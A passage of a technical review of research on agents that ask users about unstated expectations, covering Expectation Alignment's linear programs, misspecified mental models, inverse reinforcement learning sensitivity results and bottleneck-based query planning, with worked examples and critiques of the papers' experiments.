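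The agent instead looks at what the reward function would lead to in the mental model. If an optimal policy there visits a state, the user has accepted a reward function that could send the agent to it, so they can't be relying on the agent to avoid it. If an optimal policy misses a state, they can't be relying on the agent to visit it. This leaves two lists of candidates:

- **States to avoid**: those that no optimal policy in the mental model visits
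- **States to visit**: those that every optimal policy in the mental model visits

States that some optimal policies visit and others don't go on neither list. If two corridors seem equally good to the user, the agent doesn't need to ask about either. The lists contain everything the user wants to avoid or visit, plus many states they don't care about. Lava would be on the list of states to avoid even if the user had never thought of lava, because no optimal policy in their mental model goes there.

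The agent builds the lists with **linear programs**, which find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are occupancy frequencies. The main constraint is that visits have to add up: the frequency of each state equals γ times the flow into it from the previous step, plus 1 if it is the starting state. The agent first finds V*, the highest total reward possible in the mental model. It then solves two programs for each state s:

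1. Among policies with total reward V*, make x(s) as large as possible. If the largest value is zero, s goes on the list of states to avoid.
2. Look for a policy with total reward V* and x(s) = 0. If there isn't one, s goes on the list of states to visit.

An 11 × 11 grid with one state per square needs 242 of these programs, which ordinary software can handle.

### Choosing what to ask

Next, the agent looks for a policy in the agent model that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If it finds one, it doesn't need to ask any questions, just as the planning version doesn't when it can reproduce the whole imagined ending. Otherwise, it has to find out which candidates matter.

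To choose them, the agent solves another linear program, this time over the agent model. It gives each candidate s a penalty dₛ ≥ 0, which measures how far the policy falls short on that state, and makes the total penalty as small as possible. The printed version, Equation 4 in the paper, has these constraints:

- x(s) − dₛ = 0 for every state to avoid
- x(s) + dₛ ≥ 0 for every state to visit

The first works as intended, since the penalty equals the number of discounted visits to a state the agent may need to avoid. The second has no effect, because neither x(s) nor dₛ can be negative, so their sum is always at least 0, whether or not the agent visits the state. If the robot can wait where it is, waiting forever satisfies every constraint in the program, with no penalties and no questions. The constraint for states the user has confirmed they want visited has the same error.

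Mechergui and Sreedharan clearly meant "above 0". They define the expectation that way, and their proof relies on a penalty for states the agent cannot reach. Linear programs can't handle "above 0" exactly, so a working version needs a small positive number ε:

x(s) + dₛ ≥ ε.

The agent asks about each state with a positive penalty. It asks "Do I need to avoid this?" about a state to avoid and "Do I need to visit this?" about a state to visit. If the answer is yes, the agent adds a firm constraint, and if it is no, the agent removes the state from its list. It then solves the program again. It stops when it finds a policy with no penalties, or when no policy meets the firm constraints.

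### Four rooms and two questions

Suppose a robot in the kitchen has to go to the study and stay there. The user gives it a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the study. The user believes that the hall, u, leads to the study and that the nursery, w, is a dead end. In the agent model, the hall is closed and the only way to the study is through the nursery. The robot can also wait in the kitchen. Let γ = 0.9.

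In the mental model, every optimal policy goes from the kitchen through the hall to the study, with V* = 8.1. The kitchen, the hall and the study are therefore the states to visit, and the nursery is the only state to avoid. The agent cannot satisfy both lists, because it can't enter the hall and can reach the study only through the nursery.

With ε = 0.09, the last program compares possibilities such as these:

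| What the robot does | Penalty for the hall | Penalty for the nursery | Penalty for the study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits in the kitchen | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Goes straight through the nursery | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Usually waits, but occasionally goes through the nursery | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |

The third has the smallest total. A nursery frequency of 0.01 gives the study a frequency of 0.09, because the robot stays in the study once it arrives. The agent doesn't carry out this odd policy. It only notes that the hall and the nursery have positive penalties, and asks "Do I need to visit the hall?" and "Do I need to avoid the nursery?" The answers lead to different results:

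- **The user needs the robot to visit the hall.** No policy can do this, so the agent reports that there is no solution, whatever the user said about the nursery.
- **The user doesn't need the hall and doesn't mind the nursery.** The agent can now reach the study without any penalties, and it has an acceptable policy.
- **The user doesn't need the hall but wants the robot to avoid the nursery.** The robot can no longer reach the study, so the agent asks whether it needs to. If the user says yes, it reports that there is no solution.

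The question about the nursery is the valuable one. A baby may be asleep there, and the user didn't mention it because they expected the robot to use the hall. The question about the study will seem silly, since getting there was the goal. The agent asks it because the algorithm uses the reward function only to build the lists, which give the study no more weight than the hall.

The order of the questions can also depend on details of the model. If the task ended when the robot reached the study, so that the study counted for only one visit, waiting in the kitchen would have the smallest total penalty. The agent would then ask about the hall and the study first, and about the nursery only after the user had confirmed that the study mattered.

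The final policy might also rarely visit the study. If the user says no to both of the original questions, any policy that gives the study a frequency of at least 0.09 has no penalties, including one that nearly always waits in the kitchen. This is because the expectation is only that visits to the study are above zero, and the last program doesn't maximise reward. Adding a step that chooses the acceptable policy with the most visits to the study would fix this.

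The program also does not minimise the number of questions, because it counts visits to doubtful states rather than the states themselves. Suppose one route crosses three doubtful squares once each, and another crosses a single doubtful square where the robot is likely to get stuck for ten steps. The program selects the first route and produces three questions, although one might have been enough.

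### Users who make mistakes in planning

The lists are reliable only if the user correctly works out what the agent would do in the user's mental model. In an appendix, Mechergui and Sreedharan relax this requirement by assuming noisy rationality, so the user may have in mind any policy whose probability is above some threshold. A state is then a candidate to avoid if at least one of these policies doesn't visit it, and a candidate to visit if at least one does.

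Both lists become longer, and they overlap. If one plausible policy uses the left corridor and another uses the right, each corridor is on both lists. The agent cannot both visit and avoid the same corridor, so each corridor leads to at least one question. Allowing for an imperfect user could therefore require many more questions when there are many reasonable ways to do the job. The published tests assume a perfectly rational user.

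### Tests in grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes, with five random versions of each size. The robot had to reach a goal square and avoid some randomly chosen squares. The researchers gave the simulated user a slightly altered version of each grid:

- In Walkway, the user didn't know about a movable walkway that the robot could use.
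- In Obstacles, the user was wrong about the obstacles.
- In Four Rooms, the user thought some doors were off limits.
- In Puddle, the user was wrong about where certain kinds of terrain were.
- In Maze, the user was wrong about which paths were open.

As in the planning tests, the agent received the full mental model and a program answered its questions. The table gives averages for each grid size. The last column shows how many expectations a modified version of inverse reward design failed to meet.

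| Domain | Grid sizes | Questions | Seconds | Unmet expectations, modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 4×4, 5×5, 9×9, 11×11 | 2.2, 3.2, 4.5, 14.25 | 7.7, 11.8, 60, 139 | 1.6, 2.26, 2.5, 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 4×4, 5×5, 9×9, 11×11 | 2.4, 3, 4.5, 11.75 | 9.6, 13, 62.8, 135 | 1.4, 2, 4, 6 |
| Four Rooms | 5×5, 7×7, 9×9, 12×12 | 1.4, 1.8, 2.75, 4.44 | 3.1, 12.9, 71.2, 225 | 1.42, 1.07, 1.35, 1 |
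| Puddle | 5×5, 7×7, 9×9, 11×11 | 3, 5, 3.14, 2.44 | 13.2, 31.7, 42.1, 133 | 1.13, 1.2, 0.9, 1.3 |
| Maze | 3×3, 5×5, 7×7, 9×9 | 1.66, 1.66, 2.33, 7.5 | 5.9, 13, 30, 35.3 | 1, 1.36, 1.46, 1.42 |

The agent asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions and took under five minutes even on the largest grids. Mechergui and Sreedharan compare the number of questions with the number of states, which is the most the agent could ask about. On the 11 × 11 Walkway grids, the agent asked about roughly 12% of the squares.

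This is encouraging, but it's an easy comparison. A simpler agent could ignore the mental model, plan the shortest route to the goal and ask about each square on it. On an open 11 × 11 grid with a random start and goal, that route averages about seven moves, so the agent would ask roughly seven questions if the user had no objections. Walls and objections would add more questions. The averages of 2.44 to 14.25 on grids of that size don't show whether the mental model saved any questions.

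The Walkway results are also puzzling. If the walkway is the only thing the user doesn't know about, the route they have in mind should still work. The agent could follow it and satisfy both lists without asking anything, yet it asked the most questions on average in these grids. Perhaps the walkway gets in the way of the user's route, or the mental models contained other errors.

Twelve of the 20 averages, including 14.25 and 3.14, can't come from five whole numbers, so the number of runs was probably not always five. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

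Mechergui and Sreedharan also point out that their method never chooses a policy that violates the user's expectations. This follows from the design if the mental model and the user's answers are correct and the goal constraint means "above 0". But an agent also violates no expectations when it reports no solution, and the paper doesn't say how often that happened.

### Two baselines

The modified version of inverse reward design failed to meet about one to six expectations on average. It had little in common with the original by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the agent estimates a probability distribution over possible reward functions, takes a sample of them and chooses the behaviour that does best in the worst case. Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped the estimation because it was slow. Instead, they gave high rewards to the states on their list to visit and negative rewards to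 the states on their list to avoid, and had the agent maximise the total reward.

So the baseline had the same lists as their method but couldn't ask about them. When the lists conflicted, it had to guess, and it often guessed wrong. The result shows that the questions are useful but tells us little about inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be important, because a cautious agent avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as lava. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed a version that asks questions, which would have been a fairer comparison.

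The other baseline comes from *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, which deals with an agent that knows its task but not which side effects the user will accept. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The robot treats any change as forbidden until the user permits it, and it can ask one question covering up to k features of the house. It picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a better question.

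To do this, the robot needs the best policy for each combination of forbidden changes that could matter. With n relevant features there can be 2ⁿ combinations, though the algorithm skips many of them. Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 6 × 6 grids with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it took less time.

Mechergui and Sreedharan set k to 2, treated every feature as unknown and allowed 30 minutes per problem. The method didn't finish on any of them, which they attribute to the exponential number of policies it has to compute. That is a real weakness, but it's surprising that the method didn't finish even on the 3 × 3 mazes. With one feature per square, there are at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Their own algorithm took 5.9 seconds to solve about 20 linear programs for a maze of that size, or roughly 0.3 seconds each. At that rate, computing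 512 policies would take less than three minutes. The translation into features may have produced many more than nine features, but the paper doesn't describe how it was done.

The two methods also have different aims. Zhang and colleagues mostly look for one good question that improves on a policy the agent already knows is safe, while Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent keeps asking until it finds an acceptable policy or rules one out. A later method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, is a closer match. It tries to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few side effects as possible. Mechergui and Sreedharan didn't include it in their tests, but running both methods on the same grids would have given a better idea of how many questions the mental model saves.

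## What happens when the assumed mental model is wrong

Both algorithms need a description of the user's beliefs, and their guarantees hold only if that description is correct. Mechergui and Sreedharan always gave the agent the simulated user's exact beliefs, so they didn't test what happens when the description is wrong. A real agent would have to rely on an **assumed mental model**, its own estimate of what the user believes.

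### The cup that nobody washes

Suppose the user believes that the robot washes the cup as part of making tea. They ask for tea, describe their plan and don't mention the cup, because they expect it to be clean. In fact the cup is dirty, and making tea doesn't include washing it. The assumed mental model is right about everything except that it leaves out this one effect. Mechergui and Sreedharan's planning algorithm then goes wrong as follows:

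1. The agent simulates the user's plan. The simulated ending contains "the tea is made" and "the tea is made from good leaves", but not "the cup is clean".
2. The agent can ask only about fluents in the simulated ending, so the cup is not a candidate.
3. If the agent can achieve the whole simulated ending, it makes the tea without asking anything. If the ladder is in the way, it asks about the ladder, but never about the cup.
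4. The user gets good tea in a dirty cup, from a plan that the algorithm treats as certain to satisfy them.

The oracle doesn't help, because it answers only the questions the agent asks.

The opposite error occurs when the assumed mental model includes the robot washing the cup, but the user doesn't expect that and doesn't care. The simulated ending then includes "the cup is clean," so the robot will wash the cup if it can. If it can't, it may ask about the cup, and the user will say it doesn't matter. The mistake leads to an unnecessary question or wash, but the user still gets everything they wanted.

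### Why omissions are worse than additions

Suppose the user imagines their plan ending in state S, but the agent simulates it ending in S̃. The planning guarantee requires the true goal G* to lie inside S̃. If S̃ leaves out a fluent that is in S, the user may want that fluent, but the agent will never ask about it and won't notice the omission. The user doesn't need a fluent that is in S̃ but not in S, since their plan would satisfy them without it, so including it leads to unnecessary questions or extra work.

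This rule is about the simulated ending, and an error in the model can change the ending in either direction:

| Error in the assumed mental model | Simulated ending | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out an effect that makes a fluent true | May lack a fluent | Silent failure |
| Adds an effect that makes a fluent false | May lack a fluent | Silent failure |
| Adds a precondition | The plan may fail | The agent can notice |
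| Adds an effect that makes a fluent true | May have an extra fluent | Needless question or work |
| Leaves out an effect that makes a fluent false | May have an extra fluent | Needless question or work |
| Leaves out a precondition | Unchanged | Questions may come in a different order |

The last three errors are safe even when they occur together. Preconditions in this setting only require fluents to be true, so extra true fluents never block an action. If the simulated state contains everything in the user's imagined state before an action, it still contains everything in that state afterwards. By the end of the plan, S̃ therefore contains all of S, and so all of G*.

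An agent with no information about the user might assume by default that the user shares its own model, but this can be dangerous. The simulated users in the planning tests didn't know about some preconditions and make-false effects. An agent that used its own model for them would add these back, making the errors in the second and third rows. For example, the user who forgets that pouring the tea empties the pot wants a full pot left for a guest. If the agent assumes they remember, "the pot is full" is missing from the simulated ending, and the guest gets no tea.

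The rule also breaks down when every fluent has an opposite, which the method uses to guard against side effects. If the model omits the washing, the simulated ending lacks "the cup is clean" but keeps "the cup is dirty". This one error is both an omission and an addition, and the robot will try to keep the cup dirty. A cautious agent could put both fluents on its list when it is unsure. It can't achieve both, so it would have to ask, but every doubtful fact would require at least one question.

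### Reward functions can reverse the rule

The method for reward functions has the same asymmetry in its lists of states to avoid and states to visit. If a state is missing from either list, the agent may ignore the user's wishes about it, whereas an extra state adds at most one question. But adding to the mental model can shorten these lists.

In the earlier example, the user expects the robot to reach the study through the hall, but the only way is through the nursery. If the agent assumes the correct mental model, the nursery is on the list of states to avoid, so the agent asks about it.

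Suppose the user believes there is a route through the hall, and the robot wrongly assumes that the user also knows about the one through the nursery. The two routes are equally long, so both are optimal in the assumed mental model. One optimal policy visits the nursery, so the robot removes the nursery from its list of places to avoid, and another skips the hall, so it removes the hall from its list of places to visit. This leaves the kitchen and the study to visit and nothing to avoid, so the robot goes through the nursery without asking and wakes the baby.

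Leaving a route out of the assumed mental model can be just as bad. Suppose the user believes there is a short route through the hall and a long one through a muddy garden, and wants the robot to stay out of the garden. If the assumed model lacks the hall route, the garden route looks optimal, so the garden is removed from the list of places to avoid.

The lists are complete if the agent thinks the user would consider at least one policy optimal, and the user really does consider all such policies optimal. With fewer of these policies, a state is more likely to be visited by all or none of them, so the lists get longer. It is safer here to assume that too few policies would look optimal to the user, whereas in planning it is safer to assume the user expects too much.

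Tiny errors can matter too. Suppose the user thinks each attempt to get through the hall has a 95% chance of success and each attempt to get through the nursery has a 94% chance. Only the hall route is optimal for them. If the assumed mental model has 96% for the nursery, only the nursery route is optimal, and the nursery moves from the list of rooms to avoid to the list of rooms to visit.

The longer lists that Mechergui and Sreedharan propose for users who plan imperfectly offer some protection against a wrong mental model. A place stays on the list to avoid if at least one plausible policy misses it. The route through the hall misses the nursery, so the nursery stays on the list even if the agent wrongly adds a second route. This protection can still fail if the false route looks so good that the user's real plan no longer counts as plausible.

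### Asking is safer than inferring

Extra candidates do little harm in planning because the agent asks about them. They do more harm if the agent treats them as options the user turned down. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper packet, which contains more peanuts, will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

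Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four 20 × 20 grid worlds. A simulated person showed the robot the best route they knew, and the robot inferred what they cared about, sometimes while mistaken about which routes they could choose from. The typical error made no difference to the robot's performance, but a few greatly reduced it. The worst errors occurred when the person and the robot each knew routes the other didn't, and only the robot knew the best one. The person's choice could then be the worst of the routes the robot thought they had considered, so the robot inferred the opposite of what they wanted. The average loss in these cases was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot also knew every route the person did.

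Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, but this helps only on average. In another of their tests, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's model of the person also included one that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The extra route led to very poor inferences.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's planning agent also draws conclusions from options the user seems to have passed up, since it gives more weight to fluents that would explain why a plan is longer than necessary. If the assumed mental model contains a shortcut the user doesn't know about, these weights will be wrong. But the weights only affect the order of the questions, so the error can waste the user's time but can't remove a wish from the list.

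### When small errors stay small

Most of the theory on how accurate a model of a person needs to be concerns **inverse reinforcement learning**, in which an agent infers someone's reward function from their behaviour without asking questions. The agent's model includes the person's beliefs about what their actions do.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result. They represent a reward function as a set of numbers θ, and the agent picks the θ that makes the observed behaviour most likely. They measure the error in the agent's model of the person by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the predicted ones, which is zero when the two match.

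The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. However small the model error, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within that error but whose true θ is far from the agent's estimate. The proof constructs this person to be unusually likely to take exactly the actions the agent observed. In one example, a person who prefers actions near 0 is also oddly drawn to a tiny region around 1. The agent sees them choose 1 and infers the opposite preference.

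According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half of its largest possible value, which is slightly too strong. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the agent estimates 0.5, the squared error can't exceed 0.25, so the argument can guarantee at most a quarter of the largest possible value. This is still a large error. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide so precisely with the data.

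The encouraging result is that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in θ is at most

(2/c) × (average KL divergence between real and predicted behaviour).

The main assumption is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Once raising the reward for chocolate starts to make someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single θ best explains the behaviour.

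They then work out what a false belief about the effects of actions can do. If Δ is the largest gap between what the person believes about where an action leads and what the agent thinks they believe, the average KL divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)².

A better mental model gives a stronger guarantee, but the guarantee can still be very weak. One of the paper's grid worlds has five actions, a reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, which makes the multiplier on Δ at least 75,000. The unknown reward is between 1 and 4, so its squared error cannot exceed 9. Even with c = 1, the bound is informative only if Δ is below about 0.00006.

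The experiments are more reassuring than the bound. In the grid worlds, the robot moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the simulated person underestimated this. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the simulated person misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft. In both experiments, small differences between real and predicted behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The agent's estimate of the target landing position improved as the researchers moved its model from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played.

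These tests were fairly easy because the agent had to infer only one number and, in the test with people, the model moved directly towards the right answer. A real attempt to improve a mental model might fix one belief and get another wrong. Strong log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is best when the reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound in such a case could get a disastrously wrong answer without knowing it.

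Other experiments are less encouraging. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares agents that know how a person is irrational with agents that assume noisy rationality. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An agent that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

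### When small errors have no limit

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine which errors still let an agent infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. An agent that assumes people are perfectly rational loses this guarantee if its model of how they choose is wrong in any way. The lists for reward functions rely on the same assumption, which fits with how easily the nursery changed lists. An agent that assumes noisy rationality can still infer such a reward function when it is wrong about β or the exact pattern of the person's mistakes, as long as the person chooses the best actions most often.

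Neither assumption protects the agent if the agent is wrong about what the person thinks their actions do, or about how heavily the person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate expected that if the agent was nearly right about these things, the inferred optimal policies would be similar to the true ones. They later found that this is not guaranteed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that even the slightest error about the person's beliefs or discount factor can produce a distance that is at least 0.5 or as close to 0.5 as you like.

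An example shows how this can happen. A user decides whether to pour tea near an expensive carpet. A successful pour is worth 99 to them, a spill −900 and leaving the tea in the pot 0. They correctly believe that 10% of pours spill, so pouring is worth

0.9 × 99 − 0.1 × 900 = −0.9.

With β = 1, the user pours about 29% of the time. An agent that knows the values of a spill and of leaving the tea can infer that pouring seems to be worth −0.9 to the user. But if it thinks the user expects 11% of pours to spill, it will infer that a successful pour is worth about 110. The agent knows that the real chance of a spill is 10%, so it values pouring at about +9 and pours, which means an error of one percentage point about the user's belief has reversed its decision.

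If the agent also has to infer how bad a spill is, its error can be arbitrarily large. Values of −9,000 for a spill and about 1,111 for a successful pour fit the user's behaviour equally well, and they make pouring worth about +100.

Strong log-concavity rules out this last case because it requires behaviour to change whenever the rewards do. This lets Hong and colleagues prove a bound, even though Skalse and Abate prove that none exists for reward functions in general. Skalse and Abate object that real behaviour rarely points to a single reward function, and that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical. They accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the set must still include the true one.

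A further theorem covers small errors of any kind in predicted behaviour. It shows that an agent assuming noisy rationality can infer almost the opposite of the true reward function, however small the error. This may matter less than the result about beliefs, although it sounds worse, because the distance measure ignores how strongly people care. Someone who slightly prefers milk in their tea behaves almost identically to someone who slightly prefers none, so an agent can easily confuse them. A person with such a weak preference loses little if the agent gets it wrong, whereas the stakes are high in the carpet example.

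These theorems describe worst cases and don't show how often large errors occur. They are also about agents that only watch, whereas the tea-pouring agent could ask whether to pour, as long as its mental model led it to consider the question.

### Warning signs

In Skalse and Abate's theorems, the person's behaviour is always possible under the agent's model, so the agent may not notice that its model is wrong. But some errors do produce detectable signs.

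The clearest sign that the assumed mental model is wrong is a user's plan that fails in it. The user thinks the plan will work, so if the simulation reaches an action whose preconditions don't hold, either the model is wrong or the user made a mistake in the plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm doesn't cover this case, but an agent could stop and ask what the user expects that action to do. The agent should also check that the simulation's final state contains everything in the request.

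This check detects a missing effect only if a later step or the request depends on it. If the assumed mental model requires a clean cup for pouring, the plan fails and the agent learns that it has missed something. Otherwise, the plan runs normally and the agent doesn't notice the dirty cup. The agent most needs the check for effects that the user wants but didn't mention. Those aren't in the request, so the check can detect them only if a later step depends on them.

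A step that seems pointless is another clue that the assumed mental model is wrong. If the user's plan includes a separate "wash the cup" action that has no effect in the assumed mental model, the agent could remove it and get the same ending. People sometimes include unnecessary steps, but it would be worth asking what this one is for. If the user thinks of washing the cup as part of making tea, the plan won't list it separately, and the agent won't have this clue.

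The user may also volunteer a wish that isn't on the agent's list, such as "and make sure the cup is clean". The list is then incomplete, perhaps because the mental model is wrong or because the user described a plan that doesn't cover everything they want. Either way, the agent should stop treating its plan as guaranteed. But a user's silence doesn't mean the list is complete.

A person's behaviour can also reveal that the assumed model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues point out that a robot can easily detect an error when a person chooses an option it had ruled out, and they recommend that it then switch to a safe fallback policy. This partly conflicts with their advice to assume too many options, because the more options a robot allows for, the fewer choices will reveal an error. Noisy rationality has a similar drawback. It gives every available action some chance of occurring, so an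 action caused by a mistaken belief can look like a random slip.

An agent could also ask a few questions about fluents outside its list. If the user says one of them matters, the agent knows the list is incomplete. But if there are 50 such fluents and the user cares about only one, five random questions have a 10% chance of finding it. The agent would do better to ask about effects it can easily imagine someone expecting, such as a clean cup.

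## Asking when several mental models are possible

When an agent isn't sure what its user believes, it can work from a set of possible mental models instead of a single guess. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) have the agent choose questions that allow for every model in the set. One of the models must match the user's real beliefs, but the agent doesn't need to know which.

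In their example, a tourist asks how to get to a famous art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to travel above ground, crossing the river and passing through the city centre. Suppose they also want to see the centre but don't mention it because they think every route goes through it. The agent plans a metro trip, and the tourist sees only stations on the way.

The river and the centre are **implicit subgoals**, things the user wants on the way to the goal but doesn't mention because they seem unavoidable. The tourist gives the agent only a destination, with no plan to simulate or reward function to work back from, so the agent has to work out what to ask from the mental models alone.

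### Stops that seem unavoidable

A **bottleneck state** in a given model is one that every possible route to the goal passes through, however unlikely the route. Tulli and colleagues assume that every implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's mental model. The mental model and the agent model have the same states, actions, starting point and goal, and differ only in where the actions lead. The city centre can therefore be a bottleneck in the tourist's model but not in the agent's. A policy achieves the implicit subgoals if every route it might take to the goal passes through all of them, so if crossing the river is a subgoal, a policy that crosses it 99% of the time fails.

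This is stricter than the test in *Expectation Alignment*, which listed a state as one to visit if every optimal policy in the mental model visited it. A bottleneck has to be on the suboptimal routes too. Suppose the tourist knows a short route over the old bridge and a long one over the motorway bridge. They expect to use the old bridge and are looking forward to it, but it isn't a bottleneck because the long route avoids it, so the agent won't ask about it.

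In return, the agent doesn't have to assume that the user can work out the best policy. Small errors about probabilities, which could move the nursery from one list to the other, also no longer matter, because the bottlenecks depend only on which routes are possible.

The method misses some wishes even when the agent knows exactly what the user believes. It covers only places to visit, so the agent would never ask whether the robot should stay out of the nursery. It also considers states one at a time. The tourist with two bridges in mind thinks every trip must cross the river, yet neither bridge is a bottleneck. Unless both bridges lead to the same spot on the far bank, the agent won't ask about the river.

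### Finding the bottlenecks

To test whether a bridge is a bottleneck, the agent copies the mental model and changes the rewards to, for example, 1 for reaching the museum and -10 for stepping onto the bridge. The agent then finds the best policy. If some route avoids the bridge, the best policy follows it and has a value above zero. Otherwise, every trip to the museum has a negative total reward, so the value can't be above zero. The agent could get the same answer by closing the bridge on the map and checking whether any route remains.

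The test requires each action to have only one possible outcome, so the agent first applies **determinization**, which replaces each action with separate actions, one for each possible outcome. A ferry that reaches the far bank 90% of the time and otherwise turns back becomes two actions, one that always crosses and one that always turns back. A route is possible in the new model exactly when it was possible in the old one, so the bottlenecks don't change.

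Determinization also lets the agent handle infinitely many candidate models. Tourists might believe that the ferry succeeds anywhere from 80% to 90% of the time, and all these beliefs turn into the same determinized model. Bottlenecks depend only on which states can follow which. With n states there are n² possible links, each present or absent, so there are at most 2^(n²) different maps of these links. The agent finds the bottlenecks in each map and combines them into one list of possible subgoals. If the user's real model is one of the candidates, the list includes every implicit subgoal.

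### Fitting the stops into one trip

Next, the agent works out which candidates it can visit together on the way to the goal. A **maximal achievable subset** is a group of candidates that some policy is sure to visit, where adding any other candidate would mean no policy is sure to visit them all. The agent starts with the full list. If no policy is sure to visit every candidate, it tries dropping each one in turn, and repeats this with the smaller groups until it reaches ones that some policy is sure to visit in full.

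To check a group, the agent plans in a larger MDP that also records which stops it has made. It earns a reward only if it reaches the goal after making all the stops. Each stop doubles the number of states, so a 64-square grid has 4,096 states with six stops and 262,144 with twelve. A high expected reward doesn't guarantee that the policy never misses a stop, so the agent runs the bottleneck test again, allowing only the actions the policy would choose.

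This check can reject a group that the agent could manage. Suppose a bus reaches the museum in two steps and crosses the old bridge 95% of the time, but is sometimes diverted. Walking takes ten steps and always crosses the bridge. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for arriving by way of the bridge, the bus is worth about 0.95 × 0.9² = 0.77 and walking about 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. The optimal policy takes the bus. The second test shows that the bus can miss the bridge, so the agent wrongly concludes that it can't guarantee crossing it. A large enough penalty for arriving without crossing the bridge would fix this. The 2025 version includes a penalty but doesn't specify how large it has to be.

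### A decision problem about questions

The agent now has to choose its questions. Tulli and colleagues define the expected cost of asking about a candidate s as

Q(s) = C(s) + P(s is a subgoal) × V(yes) + P(s is not a subgoal) × V(no),

where C(s) is the cost of the question itself, and V(yes) and V(no) are the lowest expected costs of the questions still needed after each answer.

They solve this by treating the conversation as an MDP of its own, the **query MDP**. Each state records which candidates the user has confirmed and which they have rejected. Each action asks about one of the others, and a yes and a no are equally likely. The conversation can end in either of two ways:

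- All the candidates the user hasn't rejected fit into one maximal achievable subset. The agent then has a policy that is sure to satisfy the user.
- The candidates the user has confirmed don't fit into any maximal achievable subset. The agent then knows that no such policy exists.

Every question carries a heavy penalty. Finding a policy earns a bonus, which is larger for shorter trips but always smaller than the penalty for one question. The agent therefore prefers a shorter trip only when it doesn't need an extra question to find it.

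The solution specifies what to ask after every possible series of answers, which improves on Mechergui and Sreedharan's planning agent, which never revises its ranking. But finding the solution requires a lot of computation. Each candidate is unasked, confirmed or rejected, so there can be up to 3ⁿ states for n candidates, or 531,441 for twelve.

### A gate, a bridge and a square

Suppose the agent has three candidates for the tourist's trip: a park gate, a bridge and a square. The gate is closed. The agent can take the tourist over the bridge or across the square, but not both. The maximal achievable subsets are therefore the bridge alone and the square alone. The tourist is equally likely to care or not care about each candidate.

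If the agent asks about the gate first:

1. There is a 50% chance that the tourist says yes. The agent can't open the gate, so it stops after one question.
2. If the tourist says no, the agent asks about the bridge. A no settles the matter, because the agent can take the tourist through the square.
3. If the tourist wants the bridge, the agent has to ask about the square, and either answer ends the conversation.

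Steps 2 and 3 take 1.5 questions on average, and the agent needs them half the time, so the average total is 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 questions.

If the agent asks about the bridge first and the answer is no, it then asks about the gate, and either answer ends the conversation. If the answer is yes, it asks about the gate and sometimes the square, which takes another 1.5 questions on average. The average total is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 questions, compared with 3 for asking about everything.

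The agent should ask about the gate first because it can't settle on a trip until the tourist has ruled the gate out. It can skip this question only if the tourist wants both the bridge and the square, which makes the task impossible anyway. Tulli and colleagues sketch a proof that this approach works in general. The agent should first ask about all the candidates it can't reach on any trip, in any order, and then solve a smaller query MDP for the rest. If five of twelve candidates are out of reach, the smaller problem has at most 3⁷ = 2,187 states.

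Much of the reduction in questions in this example comes from stopping early. An agent that chose its questions at random but followed the same stopping rules would average 2.25 questions, 0.75 fewer than asking every question. Choosing them well lowers the average by only another 0.5.

### When the gate can wait

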